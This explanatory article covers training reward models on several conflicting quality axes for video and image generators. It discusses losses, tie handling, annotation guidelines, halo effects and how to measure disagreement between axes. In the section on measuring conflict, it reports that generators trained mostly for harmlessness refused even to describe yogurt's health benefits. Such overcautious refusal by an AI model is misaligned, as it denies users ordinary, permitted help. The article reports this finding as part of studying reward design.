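# Training reward models on several conflicting quality axes

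## What a multi-axis reward model is and why axes can conflict

A reward model is a neural network that scores a generative model's output for a given prompt. Developers train it on judgements from people or other models about which outputs are better, then use its scores to push the generator towards what people prefer. The technique came to image and video generation from language models, where it is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Early reward models for images gave each output a single score. Many newer ones, especially for video, give separate scores for aspects of quality such as visual quality, temporal consistency (whether objects and textures stay stable from frame to frame) and text alignment (whether the clip shows what the prompt asked for). Each separately scored aspect is called a quality axis, or a "dimension" in many papers.

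Generators need this extra step because pre-training, their first round of training, has a different target. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adjust video generators after pre-training, points out that pre-training fits the statistics of web video, so the generator tends to reproduce the average web clip, including blur and static scenes. Human raters could correct this, but they are slow and expensive, and a training run needs a great many ratings, so the reward model scores outputs in their place. Reinforcement learning can use its scores to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A simpler method is to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues did this with their image reward model, PickScore, and human raters preferred its selections to the generator's ordinary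 output 71.4% of the time.

### Backbone, head and loss

Most reward models have two parts. The backbone is a large pretrained network that turns the prompt and the output into a long list of numbers called features. The head is a small output layer that turns the features into a score. In *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues used BLIP, a pretrained network for images and text, as the backbone and a small multilayer network as the head, which produced a single score.

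A multi-axis model can keep the same backbone and output more numbers. VideoScore, a video reward model from 2024, has an eight-billion-parameter backbone. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, describe its head as a linear layer with five outputs: visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamic degree (the amount of motion), text-to-video alignment and factual consistency. *RewardVerse* (2026) describes the same layer as five heads. The two descriptions are equivalent because each output has its own weights and all five use the same features. Nearly all the parameters are in the backbone, so nearly everything the network learns about one axis is stored in parameters that the other four also depend on.

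The training loss depends on the kind of judgement. Suppose an annotator has seen two outputs for a prompt $y$ and preferred $x_w$ (the winner) to $x_l$ (the loser). The Bradley-Terry loss treats the chance of that choice as a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, y) - r(x_l, y)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

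Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is 2 higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a single score is meaningless without another to compare it with.

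Annotators can also rate each output by itself, for example from 1 to 5. The usual loss is then the squared error between the score and the rating $z$:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(x, y) - z\big)^2\right]$$

The scores now use the same scale as the ratings, so a score of 3 is meant to match a rating of 3. With several axes, $z$ becomes a list with one rating per axis, and the loss sums the squared errors across axes. *VideoScore* used squared error, and so does the more recent *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), which adds a second term that compares distributions of scores. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected both comparisons and ratings from the same annotators for its model, VideoReward, and settled on a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that also allows for ties.

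### From one score to several

Before there were reward models for images, developers relied on fixed metrics. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its caption according to a pretrained network. *FIRM-Video* (2026) notes that neither agrees very well with human judgement. In the spring of 2023, three groups trained models on human choices instead. *Human Preference Score* (2023) adapted CLIP to the choices that users made among two to four images. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt, producing 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Kirstain and colleagues built a web app in which users wrote a prompt and picked one of two images or declared a tie, and trained PickScore on 583,747 such examples. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human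 experts, although the experts did not know what the users had in mind. All three models gave a single score. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose the prettier image compared with the CLIP model they had started from, at times "at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

Multi-axis models followed in 2024. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MPS, which scores an image for aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, detail and overall preference. In its tests of older metrics, CLIP score agreed with human choices 82.69% of the time on alignment but only 61.71% on detail, which suggests that a single score may not be enough. VideoScore applied the idea to video the same year, scoring clips from 1 to 4 on five axes. VideoReward followed in January 2025, with 182,000 comparisons that annotators had labelled separately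 for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Some later models, such as VideoScore2, write out an assessment along with their scores. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) describes VideoScore2 as giving a chain of reasoning for each of three axes. *FIRM-Video* argues that such explanations are hard to verify, and builds its training data from checklists instead. In October 2026, Li and colleagues called splitting human preference into several axes a central direction in video reward modelling, but they reported that existing rewards still tend to favour sharp, stable clips, which leads generators to produce less motion.

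### Two clips for one prompt

In a conflicting pair, one output wins on one axis and loses on another. For example, a video model might generate two clips for the prompt "a dog runs along a beach". Clip A is sharp in every frame, but the dog hardly moves. In clip B the dog runs as asked, but its coat flickers. Clip A wins on visual quality and temporal consistency, while clip B wins on dynamic degree and text alignment.

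The dog example is invented, but the pattern is common. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the same situation as typical of the video pairs that developers show to annotators. One video is clean but nearly static, and the other has the desired motion but also distorted limbs or flickering. Annotators asked for a single preference often choose the nearly static one. When Wu and colleagues trained a generator directly on such preferences in preliminary runs, the amount of motion in its videos dropped substantially.

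Much of the conflict comes from the limits of current generators. Small movements carry less risk of visible errors, as Li and colleagues explain, so a generator trained to avoid flicker can succeed by barely moving anything. This is only a tendency, however. Among the results they collect from VBench, a benchmark for video generation, two methods have nearly the same motion smoothness (98.9 and 98.6) but very different scores for dynamic degree (16.7 and 96.0). The methods use different base models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a video can be both smooth and lively. A better generator might produce a clip C in which the dog runs and nothing flickers, and that clip could win on every axis.

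How the axes are defined also affects whether the conflict shows up in the labels. VideoScore has separate axes for temporal consistency and dynamic degree, so the dog clips get opposite verdicts on the two. VideoReward has a single axis for motion quality, and Liu and colleagues' guidelines list both stability between frames and clear movement under it. An annotator who follows them has to weigh flicker against stillness within one label. Splitting quality into axes therefore leaves some trade-offs inside a single axis.

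### Three ways to supervise

The simplest scheme uses one overall label. An annotator says which clip is better, and a single model learns to predict that choice. The trade-off between axes is settled during annotation, and the label doesn't record the reason for the choice. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate alignment and fidelity separately, but trained the reward model only on the final ranking. Written guidelines told annotators how to rank images when the criteria disagreed. In most cases, fidelity and harmlessness were to outweigh alignment, but an image that matched the text clearly better and was only slightly worse in other respects was to win. Under a rule like this, clip B might beat clip A if the flicker is faint but lose if it is severe.

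A second possibility is to collect a label for each axis and train a separate model on each set of labels. The visual-quality model learns that A beats B and the text-alignment model learns that B beats A, without either affecting the other. AnimeReward, a reward model for anime, partly follows this approach by using specialised vision-language models for different axes, according to Li and colleagues. However, five axes can require five backbones to train, store and run, which Wang and colleagues consider too resource-intensive and fragmented for training video generators at scale. The models also cannot learn from each other's labels, so if recognising the dog helps with both motion and text alignment, each model has to learn to recognise it separately.

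The third scheme, which VideoScore and VideoReward both follow, keeps the separate labels but trains all the axes in one shared network. The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k L_k$$

$K$ is the number of axes, $L_k$ is the loss on axis $k$ (Bradley-Terry or squared error), and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of that axis. A single pass through the network gives every score. If each axis has its own head, only that axis's loss adjusts the head, but all the losses adjust the shared backbone. The weights $\lambda_k$ determine how strongly each axis shapes the backbone's features. They are separate from the weights a developer later uses to add the finished scores into one reward, a step known as scalarization. Doubling $\lambda_k$ for text alignment therefore puts more emphasis on predicting text alignment when the reward model is trained, but does not double the weight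 of text alignment in the reward used to train the generator.

### Three meanings of "conflict"

Papers on multi-axis reward models use "conflict", or a similar term, for at least three problems. These problems can occur together, but they have different causes, and fixing one may not help with another.

**The axes disagree about a pair.** In the dog example, clip A really is sharper and clip B really does follow the prompt better. A reward model that scores A higher for visual quality and B higher for text alignment is working properly, and more training should not change that. Such pairs need a separate label for each axis, followed by an explicit decision about how much each axis should count. Another option is to avoid such pairs. Wu and colleagues generated both clips of a pair from partly noised copies of the same real video, so that the two had similar motion and differed mainly in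 local detail. This preserved motion in the trained generator, but with whole-clip labels the generator's visual quality and text alignment were worse than with ordinary pairs, partly because the new pairs were less varied. They made up the difference by collecting labels for short segments of each clip.

**The gradients oppose each other.** When axes share a network, a parameter change that helps one axis can hurt another. This is called gradient conflict, and it cannot happen between separate models because they share no parameters. The axes can disagree about a pair without causing gradient conflict. If the backbone has some features for sharpness and others for movement, two heads can rank the dog clips in opposite orders without interfering with each other. Gradients can also conflict on pairs where the axes agree, if the heads use the shared features in opposite ways. The usual remedies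 are to rebalance the losses, alter the gradients before applying them, or give each axis some parameters of its own.

**Labels are reliable on one axis but not on another.** Suppose an annotator, annoyed by the flicker, gives clip B the lowest mark for text alignment even though it clearly shows a dog running along a beach. The same annotator's low mark for visual quality may be fair. Wang and colleagues call this unevenness "dimensional heterogeneity". They argue that methods for balancing losses or gradients don't account for it, because those methods treat labels as equally trustworthy on every axis. The remedy here is to find the doubtful label and correct it, give it less weight or remove it.

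Confusing these problems can lead to the wrong fix. A filter that treats disagreement between axes as a sign of bad data would discard the dog clips even when both labels are right, losing an example of the trade-off that separate axes are meant to record. Balancing the gradients does not correct the annoyed annotator's mark and may only help the network fit it. A bad label can also hide a genuine disagreement. Once clip B has the lowest mark for text alignment, clip A may appear to win on that axis too, and a model trained only on visual quality and text alignment would get no conflicting labels from the pair.

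## Collecting a label for each axis and choosing the loss

A reward model can learn to score two axes separately only if annotators judged them separately. That depends on how the guidelines define each axis and on whether annotators give a rating, pick a winner, or pick a winner with ties allowed.

### Defining axes that raters can keep apart

Liu and colleagues divided quality by the evidence an annotator should look at. Visual quality covers what does not depend on movement: whether the image makes sense, how sharp, detailed and attractive it is, and whether it is safe. Motion quality covers what happens between frames, and text alignment covers how well the video matches the prompt. The division is fairly easy to apply because an annotator can judge visual quality from paused frames, and can judge both visual and motion quality without reading the prompt.

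Some faults still count on two axes. Motion quality includes the amount of movement, and text alignment includes whether the action matches the prompt. If the prompt asks for a running dog and the dog hardly moves, the clip should lose on both.

A more serious problem is the trade-off between flicker and stillness within motion quality. The instructions given with each video in the reward model's input call for a low motion score if the video is largely static, but don't specify how much flicker a livelier clip can have before it loses to a still one. Two careful annotators could therefore give opposite motion labels to the dog clips. The dataset would then show that they disagreed about motion quality, but not that stability and movement were in conflict.

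*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates a video's stability from its amount of movement. Its model answers yes/no questions about the video, and the paper reports how each answer correlated with people's overall preferences. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31 for questions about smooth movement and a stable picture or camera, and from -0.08 to -0.01 for questions about the amount of movement. If annotators weigh the two qualities in a similar way when they judge motion quality, a single label for motion quality will mostly reflect stability.

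The definition of one axis can also include a criterion that belongs to another. *Safe RLHF* and its successors, which train language models to be both helpful and harmless, depend on keeping those two judgements separate. However, the guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, require annotators to score a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness, on the grounds that it adds nothing helpful to the conversation. A refusal can be unhelpful and still do no harm. This rule will tend to make the two scores correlate, even if annotators follow it carefully.

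Clearer definitions seem to help annotators agree. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate language-model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was initially 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. They then settled difficult cases in the guidelines, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and agreement rose to 0.706 and 0.387. The clearer guidelines don't explain the whole increase, because the researchers also removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest of up to five annotations, which automatically raises agreement.

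### VideoReward's data

Liu and colleagues collected prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, and expanded them with GPT-4o. After filtering, they had 16,000 prompts. Twelve video generators, released between June 2023 and September 2024, produced 108,000 videos from them. Each of the 182,000 comparisons pairs videos from two different generators.

Annotators compared each pair of videos on three axes, choosing "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" for each, and also rated every video from 1 to 5 on each axis. Three annotators judged each sample independently, and if they disagreed, another reviewer decided the final label. That label gives the reward model a clear target but doesn't show whether the sample was easy or contested.

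Liu and colleagues set aside 13,000 pairs for validation, with prompts that do not appear in the training data. They also built a test set, VideoGen-RewardBench, with about 26,500 pairs from 420 prompts. Its annotators judged each pair overall as well as on each of the three axes.

### Ratings, pairs and ties

Because the same annotators gave both ratings and comparisons, Liu and colleagues could compare losses without changing the people who supplied the labels. They trained one model on the ratings with squared error, one on the pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and one on the pairs with a loss that allows for ties. All three used the same two-billion-parameter backbone. (A fourth version changed the network instead of the loss, giving each axis its own token.)

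The table shows their accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, in per cent. The upper half excludes pairs that annotators called ties. The lower half includes them, and the model predicted a tie whenever its two scores differed by less than a threshold. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

| | Ratings | Pairs | Pairs with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without ties** | | | |
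| Overall | 70.16 | 72.58 | 73.39 |
| Visual quality | 73.61 | 77.10 | 76.31 |
| Motion quality | 65.56 | 73.50 | 72.40 |
| Text alignment | 70.95 | 71.62 | 72.12 |
| **With ties** | | | |
| Overall | 58.39 | 61.22 | 61.50 |
| Visual quality | 54.23 | 52.33 | 60.52 |
| Motion quality | 61.16 | 59.43 | 64.64 |
| Text alignment | 52.60 | 53.06 | 53.55 |

Without ties, both kinds of pairwise training beat training on ratings in every row, and by the widest margin on motion quality. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators can often see a small difference between two videos even when they would rate both 4. The tie-aware loss makes little difference, though it is about a point worse than the plain one on visual and motion quality. The table doesn't include the spread across training runs, so gaps of this size may not mean much.

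When the evaluation includes ties, the tie-aware loss scores 8.2 points higher than the plain Bradley-Terry loss on visual quality and 5.2 points higher on motion quality, but only 0.3 points higher on the overall verdict. This is probably because ties are much more common on a single axis. For example, two clips of a running dog can be equally sharp and tie on visual quality, but if only one shows the requested beach, that clip wins overall. Clips tie overall only if they are level on every axis or their advantages cancel out.

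The accuracy of random scores can be used to estimate how common ties are. When scores carry no information, the best strategy is to call either every pair a tie, which is right for the tied pairs, or no pair a tie, which is right for about half of the others. Random scores reached 59.07% on motion quality. Never calling a tie would get at most about 50%, so roughly 59% of the motion labels must be ties. Similar reasoning suggests that ties make up nearly half of the labels for visual quality, about a quarter for text alignment and about a sixth for the overall verdict. These are estimates from the published accuracies, not counts.

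With ties included, the plain Bradley-Terry model for motion quality was 59.43% accurate, hardly better than calling every pair a tie, although it picked the right winner in 73.50% of the pairs that had one. Liu and colleagues found that it often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators considered equal. If a developer later adds the scores from the different axes together, a spurious gap in visual quality could outweigh a real difference in text alignment.

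The advantage of pairs over ratings is less certain than that of a tie-aware loss over a plain one. *Aligning Human Sense* found that noisier labels hurt pairwise training more than training on ratings. Its dataset, Video-Bench, consists of ratings, so its pairs presumably came from comparing two videos' ratings. If so, an error in either rating could reverse the winner, whereas Liu and colleagues' annotators compared the videos directly. Wang, Dong and colleagues also point out that Bradley-Terry scores for different prompts are not comparable, because the loss only compares outputs for the same prompt. A developer who needs a fixed standard, such as a minimum level of visual quality, therefore needs ratings or some other absolute label.

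### A loss that allows for ties

The tie-aware loss comes from a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the difference between the scores of two videos on one axis. Suppose that an annotator perceives this difference with some random error, which follows a logistic distribution. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, A wins whenever the perceived difference is above zero, which happens with probability $\sigma(d)$. Rao and Kupper's annotator names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a margin, $\ln\theta$, and otherwise declares a tie. The chance that A wins is then $\sigma(d - \ln\theta)$, and the chance that B wins is $\sigma(-d - \ln\theta)$. Written out with the scores, this is

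$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{\theta e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

A tie takes up the remaining probability:

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})}$$

When $\theta = 1$, the margin is zero and the model reduces to plain Bradley-Terry. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the general case as Bradley-Terry shifted by a constant.

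Liu and colleagues give the formula for A's win with $\theta$ multiplying $e^{r_A}$ instead of $e^{r_B}$. This must be a misprint, because the three probabilities would not add up to one, and with $\theta = 5$, the value they chose, A could never have more than a 20% chance of winning. Their formulas for B's win and for a tie are the standard ones.

With $\theta = 5$, two videos with equal scores have a 67% chance of a tie, and each has a 17% chance of winning. If A's score is 2 higher, A wins 60% of the time, ties 38% and loses 3% (rounded). The plain model would give A an 88% chance of winning at the same gap. A tie remains the most likely verdict until the gap reaches about 1.5.

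The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's verdict. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is 0.41 when the scores are equal, 0.98 when they are 2 apart and 2.52 when they are 4 apart, so training pulls the scores together. When the annotator preferred A and A's score is 2 higher, the loss is 0.52, compared with 0.13 under the plain model. Training therefore keeps widening the score gap between clear winners and losers, while the gap for tied pairs stays close to zero. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in their validation data.

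The paper reports a single value of $\theta$, although ties seem to be more than twice as common for motion quality as for text alignment. The network can partly compensate by spreading the text-alignment scores further apart, but then a score gap of 2 means different things on the two axes. A separate $\theta$ for each axis would be a simple alternative.

Under Rao and Kupper's model, the odds of A winning rather than losing depend on $\theta$. At a gap of 2, they are about 7 to 1 without ties and about 23 to 1 with $\theta = 5$. Davidson's alternative model, published in 1970, keeps these odds the same however common ties are. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses how leaving ties out of the model altogether biases a reward model's estimate of how strong a preference is.

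### The halo effect

None of these losses can correct for an annotator's opinion of one axis affecting their marks on another, which psychologists call the halo effect. A good impression in one respect raises the marks in others, and a bad one can lower them, as when the annotator's annoyance at the flicker lowered clip B's mark for text alignment.

Halo makes the axes look more alike than they are. As a simple illustration, suppose that the true qualities on two axes have a variance of 1 and a slightly negative correlation, -0.2. Now add a general impression with a variance of 0.5 to both marks, unrelated to either quality. The correlation between the marks becomes

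$$\frac{-0.2 + 0.5}{1 + 0.5} = 0.2$$

The axes now seem to agree slightly, and some conflicting pairs will have disappeared from the labels.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found a halo effect in the kind of judgement that image reward models learn from. In the study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces that were all described as AI-generated, although half of the faces were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, which differed little in image quality, participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. The effect was weaker when the instructions asked about "image fidelity/quality" than when they asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028), but it was significant under both, so better wording seems to reduce halo without removing it.

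Reward models show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and recorded how the scores of five preference models changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of them, including PickScore (0.64) and MPS (0.49). MPS learned from separate labels for several axes, so such labels evidently don't fully prevent the bias. The exception was ImageReward, whose annotators had rated each image on several criteria before ranking it. That may have helped, although the models differ in many other ways.

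This halo bias in the labels can override the prompt and so worsen text alignment in the output. When Mannering and colleagues used another preference model, HPSv2.1, to guide the generator PixArt-α towards higher-scoring images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Halo is harder to measure between two quality axes, because good outputs often really are good in several ways. In *HelpSteer2*, the correlation with helpfulness was 0.943 for correctness, 0.498 for coherence, 0.181 for complexity and 0.060 for verbosity. The high figure for correctness may reflect halo, but wrong answers are also seldom helpful. The low figure for verbosity shows that annotators did not raise every score together. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that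 several axes merged into a single impression of quality when outsiders judged conversations about films, and attributed this to halo. Correlation alone cannot distinguish halo from real differences in quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defines halo as the correlation that remains after allowing for true differences in ability, and estimates it from the residuals of a statistical model.

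A rough calculation suggests that annotators' errors did spread from one axis to another in *HelpSteer2*. In the final data, kappa was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. With that level of agreement, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of about 0.92. If their errors on the two axes were unrelated, the correlation between the averages should not be much higher than 0.92, but it was 0.943. A halo effect is one explanation. Another is that an annotator who misses a factual mistake will reasonably score both axes too high.

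Machine raters also have this problem. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) looked for cases in which an image scorer gave 4 or more on an axis where people had given 3 or less. It reports a rate of 44.4% for Q-Align, an existing scorer, and 8.6% for its own system.

### Narrower questions

One remedy is to ask annotators narrower questions. *VisionReward* divides video quality into nine dimensions and 20 sub-dimensions. For each sub-dimension, annotators pick from a few graded options, which for object movement range from static to highly dynamic. Xu, Huang and colleagues then turn the options into 64 yes/no questions, such as "Is the object's motion not static?" The answer is "yes" if the option chosen for the video is at or above the level in the question. Annotators had more than ten examples for each judgement, and their yes/no answers for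 video agreed 89.33% of the time.

Questions like these leave less room for a general impression, and they expose the conflict hidden in "motion quality". However, the 64 answers overlap. A "yes" to "highly dynamic" guarantees a "yes" to "not static", so an annotator makes only about 20 separate judgements per video. The agreement figure is also hard to compare with *HelpSteer2*'s kappa because it does not correct for chance agreement, which is high on some questions. For example, almost everyone will agree that a typical video contains no extremely harmful material. High agreement does not rule out halo either, since annotators can share the same general impression.

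A narrow question can still be difficult for the reward model. The trained *VisionReward* model was 93.1% accurate on whether a video was "not completely blurry", but only 36.6% accurate on whether it fully obeyed the laws of physics.

### Separate judgements

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had earlier asked annotators to judge language-model responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*. They gave the example of "How to become a serial killer", where a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the two responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. Agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness, compared with 61.65% when annotators gave a single preference. Part of the disagreement over the single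 label probably came from annotators weighing the two axes differently.

Dai and colleagues trained a separate model on each set of labels. The harmlessness model, which gives a response $y$ a cost $C(y)$, combined comparisons with the absolute safe/unsafe label. For a prompt with a more harmful response $y_w$ and a less harmful one $y_l$, its loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

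where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and -1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the scores a fixed reference point that comparisons alone cannot provide. A video axis with a clear pass mark could use the same loss.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up, reports that language models trained with the separate labels did better on both axes than those trained with a single preference. The two groups were also trained with different methods, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

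Separate questions do not fully prevent halo if the same person answers them one after another. In Sunkavalli's test of language models that graded essays, halo fell by half when each criterion had its own call to the model, so that the model could not see its other marks. Because people can't easily forget the previous question, the closest equivalent would be to give each axis to different annotators, which would mean paying several people to watch every clip.

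### Keeping the spread of ratings

Most datasets reduce several people's ratings to an average or a final decision. Four annotators who rate a clip's motion quality 3, 3, 3 and 3 give it the same average as four who rate it 1, 1, 5 and 5, although nobody in the second group thought the clip was average. A reward model could instead learn what share of annotators gave each rating. It could still use comparisons, since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

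*Aligning Human Sense* trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores on several axes, but its training labels do not keep the spread of the annotators' ratings. Four people rated each video in Video-Bench. The method accepts their ratings if all four agree, or if only one differs and by no more than a point. It trains a scoring model on these videos and replaces the ratings of the remaining videos with that model's scores. Every video then has one calibrated label per axis, and the target distribution puts all its probability on that label.

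The extra loss term is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. When the target is a single point, it is a kind of average distance between the predicted scores and that point, so the loss is lowest when the prediction has no spread. The term may still be useful. With it, accuracy on motion effects rose from 68.33% to 71.72% with ties included, but the test set had only 100 pairs, so the gain is about three pairs.

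The discarded disagreement may have been informative. By the method's own standard, annotators were inconsistent on 28.8% of videos for action, which concerns the match with the prompt, and on 42.9% for motion effects. Some of this must be carelessness, and some motion is hard to judge. But if half the annotators marked a clip down for flicker and the other half praised its movement, the split ratings would indicate a conflict within the axis that a single corrected score would hide.

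## Measuring the conflict, and what a single overall label does with it

Once each output has a label on every axis, a developer can check how often the axes disagree before training anything. The usual measures of disagreement can give quite different impressions of the same data.

### Correlation, agreement and conflict

The simplest measure is the correlation between two axes' scores across many outputs, which ranges from -1 to 1. A second measure compares pairs of outputs for the same prompt and counts the share in which both axes favour the same output. This share is 100% for axes that always agree, about 50% for unrelated axes and 0% for axes that always disagree. If there are no ties, the axes conflict on all the remaining pairs.

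If the score differences within pairs follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the two measures are related by

$$\text{share ordered alike} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, so a third of the pairs conflict even though the axes clearly tend to agree.

Two studies of language models report both measures. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) compares helpfulness with seven other qualities in HelpSteer, the predecessor of *HelpSteer2*, where people rated the responses, and in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares the scores that existing reward models gave to responses from a language model that had not been trained on any of these rewards.

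| Judge and data | Axes | Correlation | Ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, HelpSteer | Helpfulness and correctness | 0.85 | 97% |
| | Helpfulness and coherence | 0.64 | 93% |
| | Helpfulness and complexity | 0.24 | 80% |
| | Helpfulness and verbosity | 0.26 | 77% |
| GPT-4, UltraFeedback | Helpfulness and instruction-following | 0.70 | 84% |
| | Helpfulness and honesty | 0.64 | 82% |
| | Helpfulness and truthfulness | 0.62 | 81% |
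| Reward models, Reddit summaries | Summary quality and faithfulness | -0.19 | 44% |
| Reward models, BeaverTails | Helpfulness and humour | -0.43 | 36% |
| | Helpfulness and harmlessness | -0.66 | 26% |

(The last three correlations compare ranks instead of raw scores. BeaverTails is a set of mostly harmful requests.)

Coherence in HelpSteer and honesty in UltraFeedback have the same correlation with helpfulness, 0.635, but conflict with it in 7% and 18% of pairs, respectively. Part of the reason is probably ties, which count towards the correlation but not the conflict rate. Of HelpSteer's 48,888 training pairs, only 11,256 are untied on both helpfulness and complexity. The two axes conflict in 20% of those, or less than 5% of all pairs. Ties are also common in video labels, so a conflict rate means little without the number of pairs it is based on.

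A correlation can also mix up differences between prompts with differences between outputs. A generator does well on every axis when the prompt is easy, which produces a positive correlation even if two outputs for the same prompt usually involve a trade-off. A reward model learns from pairs that share a prompt, so the share of conflicting pairs is a closer description of its training data.

The measured conflict also depends on which outputs are scored and who or what scores them. In HelpSteer's human ratings, helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.26. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses and scored them with a reward model, the correlation was -0.16. On a second dataset, HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness models ranked only 26% of pairs the same way. However, generators trained with most of the weight on harmlessness refused even to describe the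 health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model rewarded those refusals, while another harmlessness model penalised them. Some of the measured conflict may therefore come from a faulty scorer.

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether these measures predict what happens when a generator is trained on two axes at once. The measures mostly did on HelpSteer, where training for helpfulness together with correctness or coherence improved both axes at all five weightings. Training for helpfulness and brevity, which conflict in 77% of pairs, improved both at only one of six weightings, and even then helpfulness barely rose (from 0.621 to 0.628). The prediction failed on UltraFeedback, where the conflict rates were below 20% but every generator did worse on the second axis than before training. However, many of their responses were very long and repetitive. Suppressing repetition raised scores on both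 axes by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, so the apparent trade-off was at least partly a fault in how the responses were generated.

### Motion in video metrics

For video, Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, measured how six automatic metrics based on VBench correlate with one another. The amount of motion tended to correlate negatively with many of the others. They also generated 64 videos per prompt and picked the best according to one metric at a time. Videos picked for consistency or single-frame quality tended to have little movement, and those picked for amount of motion often lost consistency.

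Some of this opposition is built into the metrics. Subject consistency measures how similar each frame is to the first frame and to the one before it, so a frozen video gets a perfect score. Motion smoothness removes every other frame, reconstructs each one from its neighbours and measures the error, which is close to zero if nothing moves. These two metrics would favour still videos even if human raters saw no conflict between stability and movement. Human labels can have a similar bias, as the correlations in *VisionReward* suggested, but the conflict between automatic metrics is not a good estimate of how much human judgements conflict.

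### Unrelated axes

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, measured conflict between quality axes in images. They used Pick-a-Pic v2, a larger version of the dataset used to train PickScore, with about a million image pairs and one human choice per pair. To get more axes, they scored the images with four existing models: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP to measure how well each image matched its prompt, and the preference models HPSv2 and PickScore.

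The aesthetic score correlated at -0.07 with CLIP, -0.05 with PickScore and 0.01 with the human choice, while PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.47. A correlation near zero means that two axes are roughly independent, so the prettier of two images is about as likely to match the prompt better as worse. Jang and colleagues instead describe the near-zero figures as evidence of "reward conflict" and of contradictory training signals. If the axes were opposed, the prettier image would usually match the prompt worse, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

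Independent axes still produce many conflicting pairs. By the formula above, a correlation of -0.07 means that about 52% of pairs conflict, compared with 50% for fully independent axes. The share of conflicting pairs rises quickly when more axes have to agree. Jang and colleagues kept only the pairs without a conflict, which meant discarding 82%. If the human choice and the four model scores were five independent coin flips, all five would agree in one pair out of 16, and the filter would discard 94%. The labels therefore agree more often than chance, though this comparison is rough and ignores ties.

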